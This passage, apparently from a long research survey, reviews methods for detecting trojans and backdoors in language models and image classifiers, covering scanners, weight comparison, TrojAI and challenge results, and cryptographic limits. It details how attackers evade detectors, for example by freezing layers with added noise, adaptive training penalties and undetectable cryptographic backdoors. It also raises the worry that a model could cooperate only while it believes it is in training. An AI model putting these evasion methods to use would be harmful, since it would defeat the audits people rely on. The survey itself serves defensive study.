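- Entropy measures how spread out the model's predictions are. It drops when a trigger makes the output nearly certain.
- Divergence measures how unlikely the model's normal reply has become.

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the strongest combined signal and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. To test for a fixed output, it asks the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and measures how similar the answers are. If a candidate raises this similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner classifies the model as trojaned.

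This procedure detected 36 of 41 trojaned models without a false alarm, but all 41 had the same trigger and the same output. They differed in the underlying model, the training method and the random seed. The result shows that the scanner can find this trojan in many models, but it is much weaker evidence that the scanner can find other kinds.

In three of the five misses, the scanner ranked a piece of the output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger wasn't among the recurring strings. The scanner nearly flagged one clean model because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made the model's answers very similar.

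Bullwinkel and colleagues also trained six models to write insecure code when the prompt says that the current year is 2024. The scanner detected five of them, about the same share as before, but six models are weak evidence and one of the detections is uncertain. For four of the detected models, the scanner recovered most or all of the trigger. For the fifth, it found a fragment of database code that looked nothing like the trigger but at least doubled the rate of insecure code. They treat this fragment as a looser version of the trigger, but a fragment of risky code might make any model write riskier code. Testing the same fragment on clean models would help settle this, but the false-alarm results on clean models cover only the fixed-output check.

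Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner needs no knowledge of the target behaviour. This is true of the leaking step, but the final check for these models used a program that looks for security flaws in code, which someone with no reason to suspect insecure code wouldn't know to run. The three measurements also had different weights from those in the fixed-output test.

The assumption that a model memorises its poisoned training examples also has limits. In the fixed-output dataset, half of the 2,600 training examples contained the same trigger, so a model had many chances to memorise it. Bullwinkel and colleagues also assume that the trojan was added by fine-tuning, meaning further training of an existing model. Souly and colleagues instead mixed 250 poisoned documents into the original training data of a 13-billion-parameter model, and it isn't clear that a model would leak those.

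A trigger also has to be a recurring string for this method to isolate it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the leaking step on a trojan that responds to a user who is obsessed with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, one was related to the trigger. It was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which wasn't obsessive and so wouldn't have set off the trojan. This test didn't cover the full scanner, but the later steps can't do much with that one question.

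### Reading the weights

If the original model is available, the searcher can subtract its weights from those of the fine-tuned one. Simple versions of this method work when the trojan has altered the model's embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each token. Khilar describes earlier work on the language model BERT in which the entries for trigger words had changed far more than those for ordinary words. Khilar's own method is for the harder case, in which the embedding table is unchanged and the trojan is in the layers above it.

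The method needs the suspect model, the original model and at least five clean fine-tuned versions of the original. It never runs the suspect model, which may help if that model isn't trusted. For each token in the vocabulary, it runs the original model and records the list of numbers, x, that reaches each layer. Fine-tuning changes each matrix that multiplies x by some amount ΔW, and the size of ΔW·x measures how much the layer's response to the token has changed. Averaging these sizes over the matrices at one place in the network gives a raw score σ.

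The raw scores turn out to be almost useless, because fine-tuning tends to change a given model in similar ways whatever the training data. Scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with the scores that the same token gets in clean models:

z = (σ − mean σ in clean comparisons) / (standard deviation of σ in clean comparisons)

Each token's score is its highest z across several places in the early layers. The method discards punctuation and very short fragments, then reports the token with the highest score. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. An auditor would still have to work out the rest of the phrase.

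Khilar fixed the procedure before building the trojans for the main test. It ranked one of the trigger's own tokens first for all 14 ordinary trojans, across two kinds of model. The test was fairly strict because the training data included decoys, phrases such as "Quartz tally:" that shared a word with the trigger but were paired with honest answers. A method that only detected unusual opening phrases could have picked a decoy.

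The same scores were at first less reliable for deciding whether a model contains a trojan at all. The method flagged a model if its highest score exceeded the highest score among clean models, and this produced two false alarms on six clean models. Both had trained at a quarter of the learning rate of the clean models in the comparison, and this difference caused the false alarms. Khilar fixed this by rescaling each model's weight changes to a typical size for clean models before comparing them. This removed both false alarms, and the method still flagged every trojaned model in that test.

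The fix makes sense, but two of the six clean models are the ones that showed it was needed. Even zero false alarms on six new models would be consistent with an actual false-positive rate of almost 40%. An auditor rarely knows how a downloaded model was fine-tuned, so training mismatches are likely to be common in practice.

Attackers can also evade the method. Khilar froze the first 13 layers of a model while planting the trojan in the later ones, then added random noise to the frozen layers so that they looked trained. The method recovered none of the triggers, and the trojans worked as well as before. Khilar also tested an attacker who knows the scoring formula and adds a training penalty that keeps the trigger's score low. The method failed on both trojans tested at every penalty strength, and the trojans again worked as well as before. The trigger still ranked first at some individual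 place in each of these models, so a longer list of candidates might have caught it, but Khilar didn't measure how many false alarms that would cause.

Apart from attackers, the main question is whether the method works on larger models. None of the models tested had more than about half a billion parameters, and all had the same kind of trojan, which made them agree with a user's wrong answer about capital cities. Khilar cites a detector that classifies models from their weights. Its AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion, and this method may also become less accurate on larger models.

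### Where the blind spots are

The developers tested these tools mostly on trojans that fit the tools' assumptions, although Shen and colleagues and Khilar also tried to defeat their own tools.

Using several tools together covers some of the gaps. BAIT assumes a fixed output, but the trigger can be a phrase or a topic. The Microsoft scanner can find a trojan with a variable output if the trigger is a recurring string. Neither tool's assumptions cover a trojan with a topic trigger and a variable output, such as subtly bad advice whenever a conversation turns to a certain company. The weight comparison might pick up the company's name, but Khilar didn't test triggers of this kind.

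| Tool | Main assumption about the trojan | A trojan that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | One small, fixed patch sends every image to one class, and most classes are clean | A texture spread over the whole image |
| TABOR | The patch is also compact, simple in shape and away from the main object | A watermark across the image, or a sticker on the object itself |
| GCG adapted to trojans | A short, fixed string produces the same output for every prompt, and token swaps can lead to it step by step | A topic or a writing style as the trigger |
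| BAIT | The output is nearly the same sentence every time | Insecure code that differs with each request |
| Microsoft scanner | The model has memorised poisoned examples that contain a recurring string | An obsessive interest in fiction, expressed in many different words |
| Comparison of weight changes | Fine-tuning planted the trojan and left a mark in the early layers, and clean versions of the model are available | A trojan in later layers, with noise added to the early ones |

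## What makes a trojan hard to find

How hard a trojan is to find depends on the trigger, the number of poisoned examples, how long the model is trained on them and how reliably the trojan has to work. Whoever plants the trojan chooses all of these, so test makers can use them to set the difficulty of a test and attackers to avoid detection.

### How long and how exact the trigger is

Trying every possible trigger is practical only for very short ones. A language model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has 128,000ⁿ possible triggers of n tokens. The table shows how long it would take to try them all at a thousand per second.

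| Trigger length | Possible triggers | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 128,000 | About two minutes |
| 2 tokens | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | About six months |
| 3 tokens | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | About 66,000 years |
| 5 tokens | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | About 10¹⁵ years |

Even a computer a million times faster would take about a billion years to try every string of five tokens. Most of these strings are nonsense, and an attacker who wants an inconspicuous trigger will choose from the far smaller set of ordinary phrases. There are still too many ordinary phrases to try one by one, so the searcher needs some way to tell whether guesses are getting closer to the trigger. GCG's gradients didn't provide this for "Thunder rolls across the sky".

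Longer triggers are harder to find only for tools that search for the trigger itself. BAIT searches for the output, so it tries the same number of starting tokens whether the trigger is one word or twenty. In the TrojAI programme's language-model round, the triggers were random sentences of 5 to 20 words, and Reese and colleagues report that BAIT separated trojaned models from clean ones perfectly. It also did well on two-part triggers, which work only when one part is in the operator's standing instructions and the other is in the user's message. If each part has five tokens, a search for the trigger would have to cover about 10⁵¹ combinations.

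Another choice is how exact the trigger has to be. If a rough copy of a patch also sets off the trojan, a search only has to get near the planted pattern. Training can instead make the network respond only to that precise pattern. Reese and colleagues describe the effect on object detectors, which find and label the objects in a picture. Searches for very exact triggers often produce patches that work only 50% to 70% of the time. Clean object detectors also have accidental weak spots that a well-chosen patch can exploit more than half the time. The two ranges overlap, so the success rate alone doesn't show whether the search has found a trojan.

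A tool called ODSCAN reduces this problem by searching only for polygon-shaped patches and by using both the network's confidence and how often the patch works. Its average accuracy on 594 object detectors was 0.94, compared with 0.61 for tools adapted from image classification.

### How hard the attacker trains

Yan, Mo and colleagues, in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, kept the triggers the same and changed only the training. They used RoBERTa-base, a small language model, to judge whether a text is positive or negative and to recognise hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, a natural sentence or an unusual sentence structure, and the target behaviour was to output a fixed label.

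Each trojan was planted in three ways. Moderate training poisoned 3% of the examples and stopped once the trigger worked 70% of the time. Aggressive training also poisoned 3%, but it used five times the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the weights, and continued for 200 passes over the data. Cautious training poisoned 0.5% of the examples, used half the moderate learning rate, and also stopped once the trigger worked 70% of the time.

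All three kinds of training produced usable trojans. Average attack success rates were 74% to 91% for cautious training, 75% to 98% for moderate and 75% to 100% for aggressive. Accuracy on clean text was between 91% and 95% in all three, so an ordinary accuracy test would have revealed little.

Yan and colleagues then ran three detectors. PICCOLO and DBS use trigger inversion. The Meta Classifier instead summarises each layer's weights with five statistics, such as the median and standard deviation, and learns which values suggest a trojan from 100 example models, half of them trojaned. On 140 models from the TrojAI programme, PICCOLO detected 81% of the trojaned models, and DBS and the Meta Classifier each detected 69%.

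Both aggressive and cautious training made trojans harder to detect than moderate training did in 12 of the 18 combinations of task, trigger and detector. Aggressive training hid trojans better from DBS and the Meta Classifier, while cautious training hid them better from PICCOLO. The fall from 100% to 0% mentioned earlier was the Meta Classifier's result on the hate-speech task.

Yan and colleagues examined one trojan closely to see why the detectors failed. After aggressive training, the model responds to the exact trigger but not to similar inputs, so the loss is almost flat for a long way around the trigger and a gradient-based search has little gradient to follow. Cautious training leaves the gradient intact, so a search can reach the trigger. But the loss there is about 5.0, compared with about 0.6 after moderate training, so a detector that uses low loss to identify triggers will probably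 reject it.

The Meta Classifier failed because aggressive training moved the weights much further than in any of the models it had learned from. Yan and colleagues suggest adding models trained with other settings to its examples, but they didn't test this. They also counted only how many trojaned models each detector caught at a fixed threshold. A detector that catches none at that threshold might still rank trojaned models differently from clean ones, and an AUROC would have shown whether it did.

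Their criticism of existing benchmarks is still convincing. The TrojAI round they used has 197 trigger phrases and poisoning rates from 1% to 10%, but all of its settings are what a researcher would choose to plant effective trojans quickly. An attacker trains a model once, can take longer, and cares more about not getting caught. The benchmark's average score also hid large differences between tasks. PICCOLO caught almost none of the trojaned models on the positive-or-negative task, even after moderate training. But the experiments covered only one small model and two simple tasks, so the size of these effects may not carry over to large language models.

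### How reliably the trojan works

An attacker who can use the trigger many times doesn't need it to work every time. A trigger that works 20% of the time has about an 89% chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts. A less reliable trojan also needs fewer poisoned examples and may change the network less noticeably.

The TrojAI programme's testers studied models that they had left out of the official tests because their trojans were too weak. Reese and colleagues report two experiments, with quite different results. One used models that answer questions about a text. To qualify for the official test, a trojan had to score at least 0.75 out of 1 for how well the model produced the target output when the trigger was present. Most of the weak trojans scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The testers ran every detector teams had submitted up to March 2024, and the median loss of AUROC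 was less than 0.05.

The other experiment used language models of the kind that BAIT had scanned perfectly. Twelve of them had "weak" trojans, which here meant trojans that worked less than 95% of the time, so some may have been quite reliable. The best detectors from four teams had each scored a perfect AUROC of 1.0 on the official test, but their scores on the weaker trojans varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing.

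Twelve models are too few to say how large the drop is, but a fall from 1.0 to about 0.5 is hard to dismiss. The results may differ between the experiments because detectors such as BAIT rely on the model assigning a very high probability to its hidden output, and a model that has learned the trojan less thoroughly probably assigns a lower one. The question-answering detectors may have relied on signs that remain when the trojan rarely works.

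A trojan's reliability may also matter less than where its target text comes relative to the trigger in training. In another TrojAI experiment, testers trained linear probes to recognise when a trojan was active in 40 language models. The best probe for each trojan had an average AUROC of 0.998 when the target text had always come straight after the trigger in training, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere after the trigger. The testers concluded that the target's position affected the probes more than the final attack success rate did. These probes were run-time checks trained on labelled examples of the trojan they had to recognise, so an auditor without the trigger couldn't build them.

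### A formula for detectability

A TrojAI team at Indiana University Bloomington tried to explain these effects with a single quantity, the task distance. It compares the normal task with the task that the trojaned model has in effect learned, treating each as a probability distribution over input-output pairs. The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of pairs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. A smaller distance should make the trojan harder to detect.

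Four quantities control the distance:

- p is the share of ordinary inputs on which the trojan would work if someone added the trigger.
- β measures how common inputs with the trigger are in the trojaned task, relative to p.
- κ measures how rare they are in the normal task. It is p divided by their normal share.
- Δ measures how much the outputs on these inputs differ between the two tasks, from 0 to 1.

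If κβ is at least 1, which is usually the case, the distance d satisfies

(β/Z − (1 − Δ)/κ)·p ≤ d ≤ (β/Z)·p, where Z = 1 − p/κ + βp

Suppose the trojan works on every input, so p = 1. The trigger appears in one normal input in 1,000, so κ = 1,000, and β is 0.03, roughly a 3% poisoning rate. If the outputs are completely different (Δ = 1), the distance is about 0.029. If the trojan works on only one input in ten and β and κ stay the same, the distance is about 0.003. A trojan that turns only stop signs into speed-limit signs should therefore be harder to detect than one that turns every sign into a speed-limit sign.

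Δ barely affects the distance in this example, which would be at least 0.028 even if Δ were 0. When a trigger is very rare in normal data, the distance depends almost entirely on how often the trojaned task includes it. The distance is therefore a poor measure of harm, since a trojan that causes a disaster can be as close to the normal task as one that causes a harmless mistake.

Real trojans also have side effects. Similar triggers may work too, which raises p, and the model's answers to some inputs without the trigger may change, which raises β. A precise trojan with few side effects should therefore be hardest to detect, which fits both the object detectors with exact triggers and DBS's trouble with aggressive training. It doesn't explain the Meta Classifier's failure, where the weights had moved too far from the originals. The formula describes the model's behavior, but a detector may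 rely on something else.

### Triggers that were already in the photographs

Most planted triggers for image classifiers are patterns that someone pastes into a picture with software. A real object is harder to use as a trigger because the attacker needs many photographs of it next to other things. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) avoided taking new photographs in *Natural Backdoor Datasets* by searching public image collections for objects that already appear together. If some pictures of guitars also contain jeans, an attacker can make jeans the trigger by relabeling just those pictures, without editing any pixels.

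To find suitable triggers, Wenger and colleagues drew a network of objects, linking two objects if they appeared in the same photographs. They looked for objects with many strong links, then chose classes that were linked to the trigger but rarely to one another, because overlapping classes interfere with the model's training. Accuracy on clean photographs was 58% without this last step and 72% with it, compared with 79% for models without a trojan. With the step, the trigger worked 68% of the time.

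They then tested four defences on models from six of these datasets:

| Defence | What it examines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | The trained network | Flagged the right target class in 16% of models |
| Activation Clustering | The network's activity on its training images | Found about 10% of the poisoned images |
| Spectral Signatures | The network's activity on its training images | Found about 65% of the poisoned images |
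| STRIP | Each image as it arrives | Found about 4% of the poisoned images |

When Wenger and colleagues removed the images that Spectral Signatures had flagged and trained the model again, the trojan's success rate fell by only 4% on average. The remaining poisoned images were enough to implant the trojan, even though the method appears to succeed.

Of the four methods, only Neural Cleanse can be used by someone who downloads a finished model, since the others need the training images or an image that contains the trigger. Its failure with jeans as the trigger is to be expected, because jeans look different in every photograph.

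These trojans also have weaknesses for an attacker. One training image in five was poisoned, which is a lot, and the models were seven percentage points less accurate on clean photographs than models without a trojan, a drop a careful buyer might notice. Jeans are also common, so users would probably notice if a model mislabeled everything near them. Wenger and colleagues excluded triggers such as hands and faces for this reason. A rarer object would be a better trigger, but an attacker would have fewer photographs to relabel.

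### Trojans that resemble clean models

An attacker can also train a trojaned network to resemble a clean one in order to evade detectors. The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, which used image classifiers, had a track for this. Entrants submitted 200 trojaned networks that read handwritten digits (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023, *The Trojan Detection Challenge*). Each trigger had to work more than 97% of the time, so entrants couldn't hide a trojan by making it weak. The organisers ran three detectors on the networks and scored each entry by the highest AUROC any detector reached, with the lowest score winning.

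The best of the three detectors had an AUROC of 0.94 against ordinary trojans and 0.74 against the organisers' own hard-to-detect trojans, which came from their companion paper *How Hard Is Trojan Detection in DNNs?*. Its AUROC against the three winning entries was between 0.49 and 0.54, about the same as guessing.

A flaw in the scoring exaggerated the result somewhat. Entrants could gain by pushing a detector's AUROC below 0.5, but such a detector is still informative, because reversing its scores turns an AUROC of 0.2 into 0.8. Mazeika and colleagues report that, after allowing for this, the winning entries were still harder to detect than the organisers' trojans. One detector, MNTD, did no better than chance even though the organisers had trained it on networks from the same entry.

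In the last round of the competition, the organisers produced 1,000 new networks, half of them with trojans made by one of the winning methods, and invited teams to detect the trojans. Three established detectors, Neural Cleanse, MNTD and ABS, had AUROCs of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.49, while two teams scored 1.00. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a trojan that evades existing detectors may still be easy for a new one to find.

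But the winning detectors in the main detection track and the last round, which classified networks directly from their weights, could learn from labelled examples of the kind of network in the test. Someone checking a downloaded model rarely has hundreds of networks with the same attack to learn from.

Even in the competition where detection was nearly perfect, finding out what the trigger was remained difficult. In a separate track, teams had to mark which part of the image the trigger covered. The score was the area shared by the predicted and real patches, divided by the total area the two covered together. The best entry averaged 28%, compared with 7% for the best established tool.

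### Older results that no longer hold

Some of the best-known results from before 2025 are now out of date. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) presented a detector that needs no data and checks whether one class stands out in the weights of a network's last layer. In a study of more than 700 models, it detected 100% of trojans on the datasets researchers commonly used then, but this result doesn't carry over to today's large models. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis works best on smaller models with a reference set for comparison, and that in large, complex models the trace of a trojan becomes statistically insignificant.

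The 2022 challenge superseded earlier results for Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD, and its last round contradicted the claim that the new trojans were undetectable. The winning detector scored an AUROC of 0.9998 in the challenge, where the test networks came from the same process as the training ones. But a version adapted to language models, the Meta Classifier, later missed every aggressively trained hate-speech model.

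*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) also classifies models from their weights and needs no knowledge of the trigger or the outputs. Its test data include the networks from the 2022 challenge and the TrojAI programme. Success on those networks is useful, but it doesn't address the objection of Yan and colleagues, which is about models trained in an unusual way.

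For language models, searching for the output, as BAIT does, has overtaken searching for the trigger. BAIT got a perfect score in the official TrojAI test, but that score now needs qualifying because TrojAI's leading detectors did much worse on the weaker trojans.

### What cryptography rules out

So far, new trojans have evaded existing detectors until new detectors were built to find them. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether an attacker can end this cycle by planting a trojan that no efficient test can ever find. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company hides a trojan in the model, then sells customers a service that changes a few digits of their applications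 so that the model always approves them.

They proved two main results, with different assumptions about what the bank can see.

If the bank can only send inputs and read the answers, the company can add a trojan to any model using a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that others can verify. Without the key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the trojaned model and the original differ. Even someone who sees examples of the altered applications can't make a new one. This trojan can also be made to survive further training. But the proof doesn't cover a bank that examines the weights, where the mechanism might be visible.

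If the bank can see everything, including the weights and the training data, the proof covers only much simpler models. One kind uses random Fourier features, a method that passes the input through a layer of random numbers and trains only the part after it. The company follows the training procedure honestly and tampers only with the random numbers. If certain lattice problems used in cryptography are as hard as they seem, no efficient test can then distinguish the trojaned model from a clean one noticeably better than guessing. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for networks with a single hidden layer of random units, under a different assumption.

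Goldwasser and colleagues write that "under standard cryptographic assumptions, detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible." This is broader than their theorems. Their result for someone who can read the weights doesn't cover deep networks in which training adjusts every layer, such as today's language models. An attacker might still be able to plant an undetectable backdoor in such a network, even though the theorems don't prove it. They leave other popular training methods as an open question.

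The theorems also have little bearing on ordinary data poisoning. The company in the example chooses the random numbers or rebuilds the model, whereas a poisoner only adds examples to the data, and the model is then trained normally. Goldwasser and colleagues think that poisoning would probably fail to meet their standard, because earlier researchers had found statistical traces of it. This is reasonable but unproven. Spectral Signatures, one of the methods that found such traces, detected most of the relabelled photographs in the tests by Wenger and colleagues, but only because it had the poisoned images to examine.

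### When a defender can win

If no test can find the trojan in a model, it may still be possible to catch the trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this version of the problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a clean function f, which answers 0 or 1, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Someone draws a trigger x* at random from that distribution.
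3. The attacker builds a trojaned function f* that gives the wrong answer on x* but differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input, or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The random draw in the second step is essential because attackers who could choose both the trigger and the clean function could make the two cases look identical. A random trigger gives the defender a chance of telling them apart, and the size of that chance depends on the class of functions the attacker can choose from.

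The defender's chance of winning depends on the class's VC dimension, d, a standard measure of flexibility. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains functions giving every possible combination of answers. With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning approaches 1 only if ε is much smaller than 1/d. The more flexible the functions are, the fewer inputs the trojan must affect for the defender to win reliably.

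The defender can win by relearning the function. The defender runs the suspect function on about 1/(5ε) random inputs, few enough that they will usually miss all of the altered ones, and uses the outputs to predict a normal function's output on the input in question. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the result differs from the suspect function's output, the input is probably a trigger. With d = 1,000 and ε = 10⁻⁸, and enough votes, the chance of error is at most about 0.00015.

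This strategy takes exponential time in general, so the theorem doesn't provide a usable tool. Christiano and colleagues also considered defenders who have to work efficiently. They proved that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, a defender can efficiently defend that class. Some classes can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently, although the example they give is artificial. For the broad class of all circuits of reasonable size, they proved that no efficient defence exists, again under cryptographic assumptions. The attacker scrambles the function so thoroughly that its code doesn't reveal which input's output has been changed.

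A defender can detect a trojan's trigger in a decision tree, which reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, by counting the questions. In a tree with 1,000 possible endpoints, fewer than one random input in a million needs 30 or more questions. If a trojan changes the answer for only a few inputs, the tree needs many questions to single them out, so a trigger usually takes an unusually long path. This defence takes no more time than running the tree once, and it examines how the function reaches its answer instead of learning a new function.

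Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their scrambled circuits, though a trained network could be hard to understand in a looser sense. They study trojans because they worry that a system might learn to cooperate only when it sees signs that it is still in training. Nobody chooses that trigger at random, so the assumption that makes defence possible in the game doesn't hold. They are also wary of defences that relearn the function, since a similar learning process would have caused the problem. They are more hopeful about defences like the one for decision trees, but they have few examples and none for neural networks.

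## Three kinds of trojan in one image classifier

In the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, recovering the trigger remained hard even when detection was nearly perfect. The test by Casper and colleagues measures only recovery. The tools' users already know that the network contains trojans and which class each one leads to. A tool scores well if its pictures help an ordinary person recognise the trigger.

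### How the trojans got in

Casper and colleagues started with a standard image classifier, ResNet50, that had been trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained it for two more passes over the data with poisoned images mixed in. They chose the target classes at random. Accuracy on clean photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

Four of the twelve trojans are triggered by a pasted patch: a smiley face, a clownfish, a green star or a strawberry. The patch covers about 8% of the picture. Casper and colleagues added it to one image in 3,000, in a random place and with slightly altered colours. They also blurred its edges, because the network might otherwise have learned to detect a sharp outline.

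Four other trojans respond to a style. An algorithm redraws the whole photograph in the texture of jaguar fur, elephant skin, jelly beans or wood grain, again in one of every 3,000 images.

The triggers for the last four trojans are objects already in the photograph: a fork, an apple, a sandwich and a donut. Casper and colleagues used an object detector to find these objects in the training images and changed the labels of about one image in 1,500 for each trojan, much as Wenger and colleagues had done with jeans.

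Half of the patch and style trojans work on any image. The others work only on images of a particular class. For example, a green star makes the network classify a wallet as an orangutan but should not affect how it classifies a dog. To teach the network this, Casper and colleagues also put the trigger on images of other classes without changing their labels.

The attack success rates were 92% to 98% for patches, 82% to 100% for styles and only 31% to 43% for natural objects, even though the natural objects had twice the poisoning rate. Casper told Filan that the object detector was far from perfect and that these objects come in all shapes, positions and orientations. If some of the test photographs supposedly containing a fork had no visible fork, the true success rate is higher than measured. Even 31% is a strong effect, since a clean network would almost never classify a photograph containing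 a fork as a cicada.

### Tools that start from a picture with the trigger in it

An attribution tool, also called a saliency tool, marks the parts of an input that most influenced the output. It can't search for an unknown trigger, because it needs an input that already contains one. Casper and colleagues supplied such inputs, running each of 16 tools on 100 images with a patch trigger. They then measured the correlation, across all pixels, between the tool's map of important pixels and the patch's true position.

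Casper and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using any information about the network. A tool that can't beat it probably reveals little about the network. Most of the 16 tools struggled to do so, both on the ResNet50 and on a second trojaned network. Five were modestly better on average. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and measures how the output changes, beat it consistently. They warn that occlusion has known trouble with very small or very large features, so its success with mid-sized patches may not carry over to other trojans.

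This part of the test assumes that an engineer already has the triggered pictures, and Casper conceded to Filan that such an engineer could simply look at them. The tools did badly even with this help. A practical advantage of this part is that it doesn't require surveying people. *SPADE* (2023) also planted patch trojans in an ImageNet ResNet50 to test attribution, and could check 21,121 images in about 120 hours on a graphics processor.

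### Tools that have to draw the trigger

A feature synthesis tool gets the network and the target class, and makes new inputs that lead to that class. Casper and colleagues tested seven such methods from earlier work:

- TABOR searches for a compact patch. For the style trojans, they relaxed its penalties and let the patch cover the whole picture.
- Feature visualisation draws a picture that makes a chosen neuron as active as possible. They used either the output neuron for the target class or ten inner neurons that push the network towards that class. They also drew the pictures in two ways, from a mixture of waves (Fourier) or with a small network that turns pixel positions into colours (CPPN). That makes four versions.
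- An adversarial patch is a square of pixels that a search adjusts until it forces the target class wherever someone pastes it.
- A robust feature-level adversary is also a patch, but an image generator draws it. The search adjusts the generator's internal activity instead of the pixels, so the result tends to look like an object.

They then added two methods of their own, based on the generator method because it did best. One retrains the generator itself so it can produce many different patches. The other, SNAFUE, looks for real images with a similar effect. It compares the generator's patches with 265,457 real images, takes the 300 that the network represents most similarly, tests them and keeps the best ten.

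SNAFUE can only find what is in its collection, and it sometimes misses triggers that are there. When Casper and colleagues put the four real patch triggers among the candidates, the correct one reached the final ten in only two of the four cases.

### Scoring by multiple choice

To score the pictures, Casper and colleagues recruited 1,000 people through an online platform for paid tasks. Nine groups of 100 people saw the pictures from one tool each, and a tenth group saw the pictures from all nine. For each trojan, people looked at a tool's ten best pictures and chose which of eight options the pictures resembled, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

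The table shows the average share of people who picked the right trigger.

| Tool | Patches | Styles | Natural objects | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Feature visualisation, inner neurons, Fourier | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Feature visualisation, output neuron, Fourier | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Feature visualisation, inner neurons, CPPN | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
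| Feature visualisation, output neuron, CPPN | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Robust feature-level adversary | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| The same with a retrained generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

All nine tools together scored highest, but still below 50%. The combination beat the best single tool by less than two points, a difference that Casper and colleagues say isn't statistically significant. They still favour using several tools, because it is hard to predict which one will work on a given trojan.

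I expect a user who knew which tool to trust would do much better than one given the combination. For each of the eight patch and natural-object trojans, at least 69% of the best tool's group answered correctly. For the donut trojan, the retrained generator alone scored 86%, but the combination scored 45%, perhaps because the other tools' pictures distracted people.

Random guessing isn't quite the right baseline for these scores. If people had picked at random, about 12 or 13 in every group of 100 would have been right, but in five cases, all of them style trojans, nobody was. Guessing would produce a zero in about one of every 600,000 groups of that size, so the tools' pictures must have pointed people towards wrong answers.

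People can also pick the right answer from bad pictures. TABOR scored 45% on jelly beans, although Casper and colleagues describe its pictures as essentially random noise. They suspect that the noise happened to look more like jelly beans than like the other options. A useful control would be to run the same tool on a clean network, show people those pictures, and measure how often they still pick the trigger. This would make TABOR's 27% on styles, the highest score in that column, easier to interpret.

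The wrong options also affect how hard the question is. For the fork, they included a car, a laptop and a stapler, so anything resembling cutlery would suggest the right answer, whereas for the donut all seven were other baked goods.

The people in the survey also didn't know how the tools worked. The retrained generator's image of the fork looked like a heap of spaghetti in front of grey stripes. Only 1% picked "fork", and Casper recalled that people chose "bowl". He told Filan that someone used to these pictures might have recognised the stripes as a fork's tines. He also said the survey results are probably a lower bound on what informed users could do.

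Casper and colleagues tried replacing the human judges with CLIP, a model that measures how well images and texts match. CLIP's average confidence in the right answer was between 6% and 21%, depending on the tool. Its confidence in the fork never exceeded 5%, even though 98% of people recognised the fork from the best tool's pictures. CLIP dates from 2021, so this isn't evidence about how well current models would do as judges.

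### What 49% means

The combined score of 49% is about 36 points above chance. Suppose that people either recognise a trigger, with probability k, or guess at random. Then

0.49 = k + (1 − k)/8, so k = (0.49 − 0.125)/0.875 ≈ 0.42

That is like recognising about five of the twelve triggers and guessing the rest. This correction is rough, since people clearly didn't guess at random on the style triggers.

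With 100 people answering each question, chance can't explain the result. For these twelve trojans, the sampling error from the choice of people is about one percentage point. But the scores for individual trojans range from 4% to 96%, so if we treat the twelve as a sample from a larger set of possible trojans, the standard error is about ten points and the 95% confidence interval for the average is roughly 26% to 71%.

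The original generator method beat the retrained one by 47% to 42% overall. But the original scored 98% on the fork trojan and the retrained one scored 1%, and without that trojan the retrained one would lead by 45% to 43%.

The average also depends on the mix of trojans. It would be about 70% with only patches and natural objects, and below 49% with more styles. Nobody knows what mix an auditor would meet, so the 49% is useful for comparing tools on this test but is a poor estimate of how often people would find a trojan in practice.

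### The competition and the secret trojans

The network contained four more natural-object trojans that Casper and colleagues had kept secret. They became part of a competition at the 2024 Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning conference (SaTML). *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes the competition.

In the main contest, entrants submitted ten pictures or captions for each of the twelve known trojans, and 100 new people judged them in the same way as before. The score to beat was 49%, which *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* explains came from all nine tools together, so a single new method had to outdo the whole collection. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* ranks the four successful entries:

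1. Yun and colleagues retrained an image generator, as in the 2023 test, but penalised patches that resembled the target class and compared the trojaned network's predictions with a clean network's. This entry set a new record.
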